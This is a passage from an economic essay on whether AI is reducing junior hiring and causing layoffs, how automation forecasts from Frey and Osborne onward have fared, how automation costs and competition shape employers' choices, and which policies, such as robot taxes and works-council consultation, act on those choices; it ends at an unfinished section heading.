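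They have some evidence that points to AI in particular. Using data on what people ask Claude to do, they separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where people mostly use it as an aid. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation above average. In occupations where a high share of use was as an aid, there was no clear effect on young workers' employment, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

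The decline among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, since they became less likely to leave jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work, rather than AI, explains much of the decline in junior hiring. Most jobs that a language model could help with can also be done from home, and exposure to AI has a correlation of 0.77 with exposure to remote work. Managers find beginners harder to train and supervise from a distance. In one study they cite, software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18% more feedback.

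Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When analyzed separately, AI and remote work each seemed to reduce the share of new hires going to junior workers by about 5 percentage points in occupations with high exposure, such as financial analyst, compared with those with low exposure, such as carpenter. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI mostly disappeared. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors than similar firms.

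If Lambert and Schindler are right, many beginners missed out on jobs because of how employers organized remote work, and better training and supervision could bring some of those jobs back even if AI does not change. But they compare junior with senior hiring only up to 2025, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result from their payroll data. Adjusting for remote work shrinks their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 18 to 15 percentage points. AI exposure still predicts a fall in junior hiring when they follow Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. They also identified junior workers by position and work history instead of age,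 which may contribute to the difference.

Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. The 18-point gap falls to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. AI may be particularly good at work that people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates.

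The reversal of the pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. During the boom, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. By mid-2026, relative employment had fallen by about 30 points from that peak, of which the reversal accounts for 13. The decline continued for more than three years after relative employment had returned to its earlier level.

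The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national decline. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed occupations, while a large Census Bureau survey shows a gap of 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps, of over 20 points, in professional, information and financial services, but their results differ for education, health care and public administration. The evidence of a decline is therefore much stronger for white-collar industries than for the whole economy.

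In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used US data for June to August 2026 and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This does not rule out the payroll results, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now waits tables counts as employed.

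Young Americans without degrees have recently done slightly worse than graduates, according to *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. We would expect the opposite if AI were the main problem and mostly affected graduate work. But many jobs exposed to AI, such as receptionist and office clerk, do not require a degree, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap among occupations with few graduates.

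European evidence for an effect is weaker. Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker studied Germans aged 20 to 29 in an October 2026 article. According to Rost and Stephany, they found slightly lower employment in exposed jobs, but the difference was not statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and, as Lambert and Schindler note, estimated little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. That was in late 2024, and AI has improved considerably since then.

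An International Monetary Fund study published in October 2026 covers online job advertisements in 110 economies. Advertisements for occupations exposed to AI declined relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but Rost and Stephany report that the decline was not significantly larger for junior jobs. AI may therefore be reducing demand for certain kinds of work without affecting beginners much more than senior workers.

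AI has probably contributed to the decline in junior hiring in American white-collar industries, but there is not enough evidence to call it the main cause. The national payroll data also cannot show whether managers acted on what AI could already do or on what they thought it would do soon.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so AI would account for about 0.3% of the total even if every company gave the true reason.

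The pace of job cuts attributed to AI has increased, however. *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 116,175 attributed to AI between January and its report for August 2026. AI had become the leading reason American employers gave for job cuts. Companies do not always carry out announced cuts in full, though.

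When a company blames AI for a layoff, AI may already be doing the work, or managers may only expect it to. Managers may also be using AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. All three can be true of one layoff. Suppose a company dismisses 40 of its 200 customer-service staff and blames AI. It has lost customers, so it gets 10% fewer enquiries and needs 20 fewer people. A chatbot resolves 5% of the remaining enquiries, doing the work of another nine. The managers cut the other 11 jobs because they think the chatbot will improve.

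| Why the jobs went | Jobs | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The company lost customers | 20 | Enquiries fell before the layoff, and rivals without a chatbot made similar cuts |
| The chatbot already did the work | 9 | The chatbot was resolving enquiries before the layoff, and service did not get worse afterward |
| Managers expected the chatbot to improve | 11 | Waiting times, overtime or rehiring increased afterward, unless the chatbot did improve |

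Outsiders rarely have this information. A company that wants to impress investors may attribute job cuts to AI rather than admit that it has lost customers or hired too many people. Others may leave AI out of their announcements because they fear bad publicity.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed its decision only after the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August it apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers keep them.

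There is also some evidence that business conditions influence how managers talk about AI. In the German survey, 42% of firms whose revenue was falling, and which expected it to fall further, said AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. The share expecting a substantial reduction was 15.5% in the first group and 5.6% in the second. Rost and Stephany found these differences in an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered, and only 129 firms were in sustained decline.

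Managers at struggling firms may be blaming AI for cuts forced by weak sales. They may also have a stronger reason to use AI to save money, and reorganizing interrupts less work when business is slow. But weak sales cannot explain all of the managers' expectations, because growing firms were almost as likely as firms with falling revenue to expect AI to reduce their entry-level hiring (about 40%). Growing firms were also more likely than the middle group to expect AI to increase it (11% against 4.5%).

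Unemployment claims record job losses whatever reason the employer gave, so they avoid the problem of unreliable explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California's claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Researchers using these records can still mistake the effects of a downturn in the technology industry for those of AI.

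### Hiring people back

Several companies that sell research or recruitment services say that employers regret replacing people with AI. According to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026), the research and advisory firm Forrester reports that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI, and expects employers to quietly reverse half of these layoffs. Gartner predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that had cut customer-service staff because of AI would refill the positions under new names by 2027. Tilo reports that in September Gartner predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the workers they had laid off for AI.

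These predictions are about different things. Suppose ten companies each lay off 100 people, and five of them hire back ten each. Half of the companies have rehired, but they have refilled only 5% of the jobs. Headlines about "half of companies" can therefore refer to a small share of the jobs cut.

The forecasters also disagree about what rehiring will cost. Gartner expects that it will often cost much more, while Forrester expects the jobs to return overseas or at significantly lower pay. If Forrester is right, the AI could not do the work without people, but the original workers still lost their jobs, and the employer used AI as a step toward cheaper labor. Anyone who counted only refilled positions would mistake this for a recovery.

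According to TechSpot, a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by the recruitment company Robert Half found that about 29% of companies had rehired for roles they had eliminated, and that the share was 44% in finance. About 40% of the managers said that AI could not replace knowledge of how the company worked, 38% said they had underestimated the need for people to check quality, and 35% said the productivity gains were disappointing.

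All of these firms benefit from such findings. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and Gartner and Forrester sell advice to executives who worry about getting AI wrong. Their figures may still be accurate, but the forecasts should count for less than records of who returned to which job. The Robert Half survey is somewhat better evidence because it asked about past decisions, although it does not show what share of the lost jobs came back.

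Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its automation of customer service. In February 2024 it said that its customer-service chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the chatbot, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents.

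### Were the managers wrong, or only early?

The reversals may mean that managers acted before the technology was ready. The reasons given in the Robert Half survey and the mistake at Commonwealth Bank support this reading. If it is right, the first round of AI layoffs depended more on managers' beliefs than on technical capability, and better-informed managers would have made fewer of them. Competition does not seem to have forced these cuts, since the companies could afford to undo them.

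The other reading is that the same cuts would work with later models, because AI can improve a great deal between a layoff and a decision to rehire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that the best score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. A manager who replaced programmers with AI in 2023 would have been badly mistaken, but less so a year later. Companies that refill jobs in 2026 may therefore eliminate them again.

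Better models will not solve every problem that led companies to rehire. More reliable AI needs less checking, so quality control may become less of a problem for the 38% of managers who underestimated it. But a more capable model cannot use knowledge of how the company works if only a dismissed employee had it and nobody wrote it down. Companies could record more of this knowledge before their next round of cuts.

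A high rate of reversals also does not prove that managers judged the odds badly. Suppose eliminating a job saves a company $60,000 if the AI can do the work, and costs it $40,000 in errors, lost customers and recruitment if it can't. The company comes out ahead on average if the AI has more than a 40% chance of being able to do the work. If the chance is 50%, the company would have to refill about half of the jobs it cut, but would still gain an average of $10,000 per job. The workers lose their jobs in both cases, and the manager's calculation leaves out what they lose.

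Waiting for workers to quit is often a cheaper way for a company to find out whether AI can do their work than dismissing them, unless few people quit or the company urgently needs to save money. The company can leave posts empty while it tests the AI, and start recruiting again if the results are poor. Two managers with the same doubts about the technology can therefore reasonably make different choices, depending on their company's situation. The choice matters most to the workers who would be dismissed if the company didn't wait.

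Researchers would need to follow particular positions for several years to find out which reading is right. If companies refill jobs and then eliminate them again once AI improves, without a drop in sales or quality, the first cuts came too early. If the jobs last through several generations of better models, the managers misunderstood the work.

Mistakes are harder to see when a company underestimates AI, or when it overestimates AI and freezes hiring instead of laying people off. A company that only stopped hiring has nobody to rehire, so it will not appear in any count of reversals. If it starts recruiting beginners again in 2027, many of the jobs will go to that year's graduates rather than to the people it would have hired in 2025.

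## Can job losses be forecast from what AI can do?

Knowing what AI can do helps to predict which jobs it will affect, but not how many it will eliminate or when. A 2013 study estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of being automated by computers. The number of high-risk jobs in rich countries later grew, though more slowly than the number of other jobs. Later researchers also considered the cost of the systems, which rules out most automation if each firm has to build its own but very little if firms can share one. Forecasters who agree about what AI can do may still differ thirtyfold in the job losses they predict. As AI improves, some employers will probably have less choice about using it, though laws and customers may protect jobs that managers would be unable to keep.

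### From 47% to 9%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, first labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. With machine-learning researchers, they read each one's description in a US Labor Department database and marked the occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

They used nine of the database's ratings to extend these judgments to other occupations. The ratings cover handling objects, being creative and dealing with people, which they expected to be hard for computers. The scale for manual dexterity, for example, runs from screwing in a light bulb to performing open-heart surgery. They trained an algorithm on the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and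 these employed 47% of American workers.

When the researchers hid half of the labels, the algorithm reproduced them well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers' judgments were therefore consistent with the ratings, but they could still have been wrong.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues therefore used a survey in which workers in 21 countries described their own tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks, then scored each worker instead of each occupation. Only 9% of workers scored above 70%,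 both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries.

A 2017 follow-up study applied both approaches to the same American data. Scoring whole occupations put 38% of jobs at high risk of automation, compared with 9% when scoring individual workers. Most of the gap between the two famous figures therefore comes from whether occupations or workers are scored, not from how capable computers are.

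The 9% estimate was built from Frey and Osborne's scores, so it is not an independent estimate of capability either. Part of the drop may also come from the 70% cutoff, under which a worker at 69% counts as safe. Statistical predictions for individuals tend to bunch around the average, so fewer of them pass the cutoff.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

Neither team predicted how many jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne did not try to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, and they considered only the work machines could take over, not the jobs growth might add. They called the 47% potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two." But they also described high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon," which gave readers some reason to take the figure as a forecast. Arntz and colleagues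 warned that firms adopt technology slowly, that workers can switch to other tasks, and that new technology also creates jobs.

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in the OECD paper *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?*, checked a related set of risk scores against employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones, so high-risk occupations ended the period about 10% smaller than if they had kept pace. Total employment grew in every country, and grew faster in those that started with more high-risk jobs.

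The scores were therefore somewhat useful for ranking occupations, but not for predicting total employment. Even the slower growth may not be due to automation, because routine jobs were already in relative decline for other reasons, such as foreign competition.

*Growth Trends for Selected Occupations Considered at Risk from Automation* (Handel, 2022), written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined occupations that writers on automation had often named as threatened. It found little sign that job losses had sped up or broken with earlier trends. The study predates ChatGPT, so it shows how well the forecasts did in the 2010s but not how language models have affected jobs since.

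In another test, *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores with workers' risk of claiming unemployment benefits between 2010 and 2020. Frey and Osborne's score, which rates job titles, explained 0.1% of the variation in this risk across broad groups of occupations, states and months, while the score by Arntz and colleagues, which rates workers' tasks, explained 10.7%. No score could have come close to 100%, because a fixed score for an occupation cannot explain why unemployment rises in a recession.

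Frey and Osborne also misjudged some of the technology. To illustrate their method, they wrote that computers were more likely to replace a dishwasher than a public relations specialist, because washing dishes takes little social intelligence. In 2013, even conversation by text was too hard for computers, but language models can now draft a press release. Restaurants still pay people to wash dishes. Frey and Osborne did expect software engineers' work to become largely automatable, a prediction that looks much more accurate now than it did for most of the following decade.

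### Counting the cost of the machine

Capability scores don't include cost, so a task can count as exposed even if automating it would cost more than it would save. Svanberg and colleagues tried to account for cost in computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that people do largely by looking, such as inspecting products for defects, and asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of a system that would match that accuracy and compared it with the cost of the workers over five years.

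In one example, a bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that spotted spoiled food would save it about $14,000 a year. A custom system would cost roughly $1.8 million to build and $240,000 a year to maintain, excluding data and computing. On those figures, a business would need about 220 bakers for the system to pay for itself.

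Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in American businesses. Firms would have found it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, or 0.4% of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If data and computing were free and a small engineering team could do the remaining work, the 23% would rise to 49%. In the bakery example, the system would then pay off with about 55 bakers, far more than five.

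*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, models firms that can automate part of a task. In the model, each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may do best to let AI handle the easy cases and keep people for the rest. In one calculation, a small system for sorting images into two categories saves 80% of the labor, and a much larger one saves 91%. With 500 categories, the small system saves only 35% and the large one 75%.

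Suppose a firm pays $100,000 in wages for the two-category work. The small system costs $20,000 and saves $80,000 in wages, a net gain of $60,000. The large one costs $40,000 and saves $91,000, a net gain of $51,000. The firm therefore buys the small system and keeps people for a fifth of the work. If ten such firms share the cost of a system, each gains $78,000 from the small one and $87,000 from the large one, so they choose the large one and automate more of the workers' tasks.

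Sharing matters just as much in the two papers' estimates:

| Who shares each system | Vision pay worth automating, Svanberg and colleagues | Vision pay worth automating, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* | Of which full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 23% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole economy | 88% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

The 2026 paper concludes that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Its figures support this only when each firm builds its own system. When the whole economy shares one system, full automation is better for nearly all of the work. The paper gives good reasons why sharing is hard. A system trained on one firm's X-rays may not work on another's ultrasounds, and firms may refuse to share their data. But AI companies already sell the same general-purpose models to firms in every industry.

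The newer paper counts only the part of each task that depends on sight, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% does not mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. The newer paper also takes its prices for engineers, data and computing from the older one, so it cannot show how much falling costs have changed the result.

In simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026 if systems became 50% cheaper every year from 2022. If they became 10% cheaper a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042. In the faster case, firms that automated as soon as it was worthwhile would remove 6% to 8% of pay for vision work in the peak years, or about 0.1% of all pay. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the team expected a burst of automation followed by a slower phase, as firms waited for much cheaper AI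 or new ways of selling it.

The larger change since then may be that many firms no longer need a custom system. If a general-purpose model can already recognize spoiled flour in a photograph, the bakery need not pay $1.8 million to develop one. At $2,000 a year for the camera and the model, it would save $12,000. In 2024 the researchers thought it unlikely that general models would entirely replace specialized ones, partly because they suspected that progress would slow, which it has not. Their other reason still applies in many workplaces, where no camera records the work, so there are no images for a model to analyze and little data to train it on. The 23% estimate is therefore out of date, and the true figure is probably much higher, but neither paper shows by how much.

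### A forecast in four steps

Even a perfect cost estimate shows only which tasks firms would gain from automating. A forecast of job losses also has to say how many firms will have done it by a given date, and what happens to employment when they do:

jobs lost = F × P × A × J

F is the share of all work that AI can do, P is the share of that work worth automating, and A is the share of the work worth automating that firms have automated by a given year. J is the number of jobs lost for each job's worth of work automated, after accounting for any growth in demand.

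J is the least familiar of these. In the office of 100 clerks, software took over 40 jobs' worth of work. If lower prices increase the office's output by 25%, the office needs 75 clerks, so it has lost 25 of those 40 jobs and J is about 0.6. If output grows by 50%, the office needs 90 clerks and J is 0.25. If output doubles, the office needs 120 clerks, and J is negative because automation has added jobs. J also stays low for a while if managers do not combine the remaining work into fewer jobs.

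Now suppose two forecasters agree that AI can do half of all work and are asked about 2032. These numbers are illustrative:

| | Slow forecast | Fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
| F: work that AI can do | 50% | 50% |
| P: share worth automating | 30% | 80% |
| A: share of that automated by 2032 | 25% | 70% |
| J: jobs lost per job's worth automated | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Jobs lost** | **0.75%** | **22.4%** |

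In a country with 100 million jobs, the slow forecast is a loss of 750,000 jobs and the fast one a loss of 22.4 million. The forecasters differ by at most a factor of four on any one number, but these differences multiply to a factor of 30. If both learned that AI could do 90% of all work, their forecasts would rise to 1.35 million and about 40 million, still a factor of 30 apart.

Frey and Osborne's 47% resembles F, although it counts whole jobs. Svanberg and colleagues estimate F and P for vision tasks. Prices and laws strongly influence P, while managers have more influence over A and J. A forecast that uses only F can be right about whether a job will eventually be automated but badly wrong about when, as it would have been for AT&T's operators.

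Multiplying averages like this is crude because the terms affect each other. Cheaper AI makes more work worth automating and speeds up adoption, but it may also lower prices enough to increase demand, which would reduce the number of jobs lost per task. The formula also leaves out jobs that automation creates elsewhere in the economy. Its main advantage is that researchers can check each term separately. If job losses in 2032 are much smaller than the fast forecast, surveys of firms could show whether they never adopted the AI or adopted it and kept their staff.

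### What forecasters expect from AI

Many predictions about "when AI will take our jobs" cover only what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

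To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

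The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though multiplying two medians is a rough method.

We also can't infer from the date when people will lose their jobs. If a professional costs $60 an hour, a system that did the same work for $300 an hour would qualify as AGI, but few employers would want it as a replacement. Job losses could also come earlier, because the definition requires AI to excel in every non-physical occupation. A cheap system that did all the work of accountants but no other job would not qualify, although it could displace most accountants decades before 2050.

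The panel also forecast a narrower measure of capability from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More capable models have come out since. The median expert had expected eight-hour tasks only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

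This measure shows how quickly F can change, and that even experts can be too slow to update it. It is not a count of replaceable programmers, because a worker who failed at one task in five would not last long in most jobs.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate survey, asked about jobs directly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists surveyed put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%. Yet they and the other groups expected only a small decline in the share of Americans working or looking for work, much of it due to aging.

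When the survey asked experts to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, they expected that share to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, or 10 million lost jobs, to AI. This is roughly 6% of current American employment, well between the slow and fast forecasts in the example. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better measurements of AI's abilities would not settle most of their disagreement.

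### Does better AI leave employers less choice?

The forecast of slow job losses depends on many employers either not using AI that would save them money, or using it and keeping their staff. There are two good reasons to think both will become harder as AI improves.

An AI agent that can do a whole job requires less reorganization than software that does part of one. Software that does part of everyone's work saves no wages until managers combine the remaining work into fewer jobs. If an agent can do everything one analyst does, from reading the request to sending the report, the firm can leave the next analyst vacancy unfilled and change little else.

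The other reason is competition from new firms that use AI from the start and have no staff to dismiss or old procedures to replace. Suppose an established company spends $60 on labor and $30 on other things for every $100 of sales, and keeps $10 as profit. If AI can save a tenth of the labor cost, a new rival can charge $94 for the same goods and still make $10. The established company can match that price, keep everyone and make $4. If AI can save three quarters of the labor cost, the rival can charge $55. The established company's costs are still $90, so it has to automate or close.

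Managers can choose only what their firm could survive, so their freedom to ignore AI depends on how its savings compare with the firm's profit margin. They can ignore weak AI, which saves less than the margin, but in a competitive market they can't ignore strong AI, which saves several times the margin.

A company without competitors can still charge $100, keep all its staff and make $10. Its managers are as free to do this as before, but it now means giving up $45 in profit instead of $6. They could also keep half of the workers whom AI could replace and still earn much more than they used to. Stronger AI therefore removes managers' discretion mainly where customers can easily switch to a cheaper firm.

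Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organizations to change more slowly. They list regulation, professional norms, organizational inertia and political pushback among the obstacles to AI. Self-driving cars, for example, face resistance even though they are safer than human drivers, and some rules bar AI from giving legal advice.

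Liability can also keep a worker in a job that AI could do for less. Suppose a worker costs $30 per case and an AI system costs $5, but a serious mistake costs the firm $40,000. If the worker makes one in every 4,000 cases and the AI makes one in every 1,000, mistakes add $10 to the worker's cost and $40 to the AI's. The worker is then cheaper, at $40 per case against $45. If the AI becomes as reliable as the worker, its cost drops to $15 and the firm has a strong reason to switch. In the model by Banerjee and colleagues, a task can move abruptly from people to AI once AI's total cost falls below the worker's, so a long period without job losses is weak evidence that a job is safe.

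Better AI does not help much if nobody can tell that it is better. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption of AI lags decades behind its invention. One example is software made by the medical-records company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A hospital manager who remembers that episode might reasonably want years of evidence before relying on a better system.

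Checking AI's work is easiest when the result is clearly right or wrong. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on such tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They tested only one difficult kind of work, with models from mid-2026, and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

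These obstacles slow displacement, but many of them do not give managers a choice. If the legislature requires a pharmacist to approve each prescription, a pharmacy owner has to keep a pharmacist, whether or not the owner would prefer to automate the job. Customers who insist on talking to a person, or an insurer that refuses to cover an AI's mistakes, can protect a job in the same way.

New AI-based firms can avoid an established company's inertia, but not a licensing law that covers the whole industry. AI may also help established companies reorganize, which would reduce their inertia but leave the law unchanged. Employers will therefore probably have to automate soonest in work that is digital, easy to check, lightly regulated and sold in competitive markets. A company that converts old software for other businesses may have little choice but to automate within a few years, while a hospital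 with the same AI could keep its staff for much longer, whether or not its managers wanted to.

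## Which policies act on the employer's choice?

Governments can make it more expensive to buy a machine or to dismiss the worker it replaces, and they can give workers a say in the decision. Economic theory supports a small or temporary tax on automation more strongly than a large permanent one. Chinese courts have ruled that replacing someone with AI is not in itself a legal reason to dismiss them, but employers there can still stop hiring. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether automation contributed to their layoffs, and in the first year none said yes.

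### Taxing the machine

A tax on automation changes the cost comparison a firm makes before adopting a machine. In the earlier example, a firm replaces a $30 worker with a $25 machine, although the worker would produce only $22 of value elsewhere. A $6 tax on the machine would save the job and prevent the $3 loss to the economy. But the same tax would also stop a firm from replacing a $22 worker, who would produce $22 of value elsewhere, with a $17 machine, and the economy would lose $5. To tax only the first machine, the government would need to know which jobs pay rents.

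The classic argument against taxing machines comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. If a government can tax every good and every kind of labor at a separate rate, it should use those taxes to redistribute income and leave firms' choice of equipment alone. Economists who favor an automation tax usually start from the limits on the taxes real governments can set.

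In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume that robots replace routine workers, that people choose an occupation when young, and that older routine workers cannot switch. In their model, the government can tax income but cannot set a different rate for each occupation. A robot tax then helps routine workers by raising their wages relative to everyone else's. The best policy in this model is to tax robots until these older workers retire. By then, younger people have chosen their occupations knowing about the robots.

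*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) makes fewer assumptions about how the economy works. It derives a formula for the best tax from estimates of how robots change wages at different income levels, again assuming that income tax cannot fully compensate the losers. For the United States, the formula gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. At 3.7%, the $25 machine would cost about $25.93, so the tax would save a job only where the worker and the machine already cost nearly the same. The paper also shows that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is still growing.

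Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for slowing automation even if the government does not care about inequality. They assume that displaced workers take time to move to new work and cannot borrow enough to get through it. Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year but raises their pay by a total of $12,000 a few years later. The worker would gain overall if they could borrow at a low rate, but without a loan they may lose their home. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. In the model, the government should slow automation while workers are moving to new work and then stop intervening. The case is weaker if the government can get money to displaced workers quickly.

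Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas arrive at a much larger tax because they are trying to correct the loss of customers' spending. In their example of seven competing firms, automating a $100 task costs the industry $35 in sales, of which $30 falls on rivals. They would tax the firm that automates by that $30, which would double the cost of using AI for the task. The table applies their formulas to the same example, in which displaced workers initially replace 30% of their lost income:

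| Policy | Share of tasks each firm automates | Share that would maximize the firms' combined profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| 25% tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining raises replaced income to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| $30 tax per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income goes to people with and without jobs, so it does not change what a firm gains by automating. A firm that pays a 25% profit tax keeps three quarters of the gain, so it still has a reason to automate. Retraining narrows the gap between the two columns from 30 percentage points to 17, but by making more automation worthwhile rather than by restraining firms. Firms could agree to automate less, but each would profit by breaking the agreement.

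The $30 tax, like the model, leaves out customers' gains from lower prices. It would also be hard to collect. An office might buy one AI subscription that helps some of its staff and replaces others, and the invoice would not distinguish the two uses. Governments have mostly avoided the problem. South Korea came closest to a robot tax in 2017, when it announced a cut in its tax break for investment in automation, but that cut reduced a subsidy rather than imposing a tax.

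No one has measured how a real automation tax affects jobs. The closest evidence comes from the American tax break for equipment, which raised employment at the factories that gained most from it. A tax broad enough to cover all machinery might therefore reduce employment at the firms that pay it.

### A say before the machine arrives

Consultation rights apply when a firm is deciding how to introduce a technology and redesign the work. A German employer with more than 20 employees must consult its works council, if it has one, before introducing fundamentally new working methods. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board can force the employer to compensate the workers who lose out, but it cannot stop the change. Since 2021, councils that have to assess an AI system have been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

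Workers have more power when an employer needs their agreement than when it only has to consult them. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have a contract that bans fully automated terminals until 2030, so the ports cannot build one before then just by consulting them. In Germany, employers need the works council's agreement for some changes, such as introducing software that can monitor staff, but not for the decision to automate.

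The best evidence for consulting workers comes from the German factories described earlier, where works councils helped existing workers keep their jobs but did not detectably change total employment. Consultation can also reveal mistakes about what a technology can do. The union at Commonwealth Bank of Australia could dispute the bank's claims about its voice bot because union members were answering the phones.

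The main side effect is that consultation gives a say to people who already have jobs but not to people looking for work. Consultation also takes time, and many small workplaces have nobody to consult. A regulator could represent a wider group. *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) reports that Ma Yide, a delegate to China's national legislature, has proposed that companies submit an employment impact assessment before they replace workers with AI on a large scale. Regulators would evaluate the system before the company could use it, so they would have to predict its effect on jobs when least is known about it.

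### Zhou's case and the cost of dismissal

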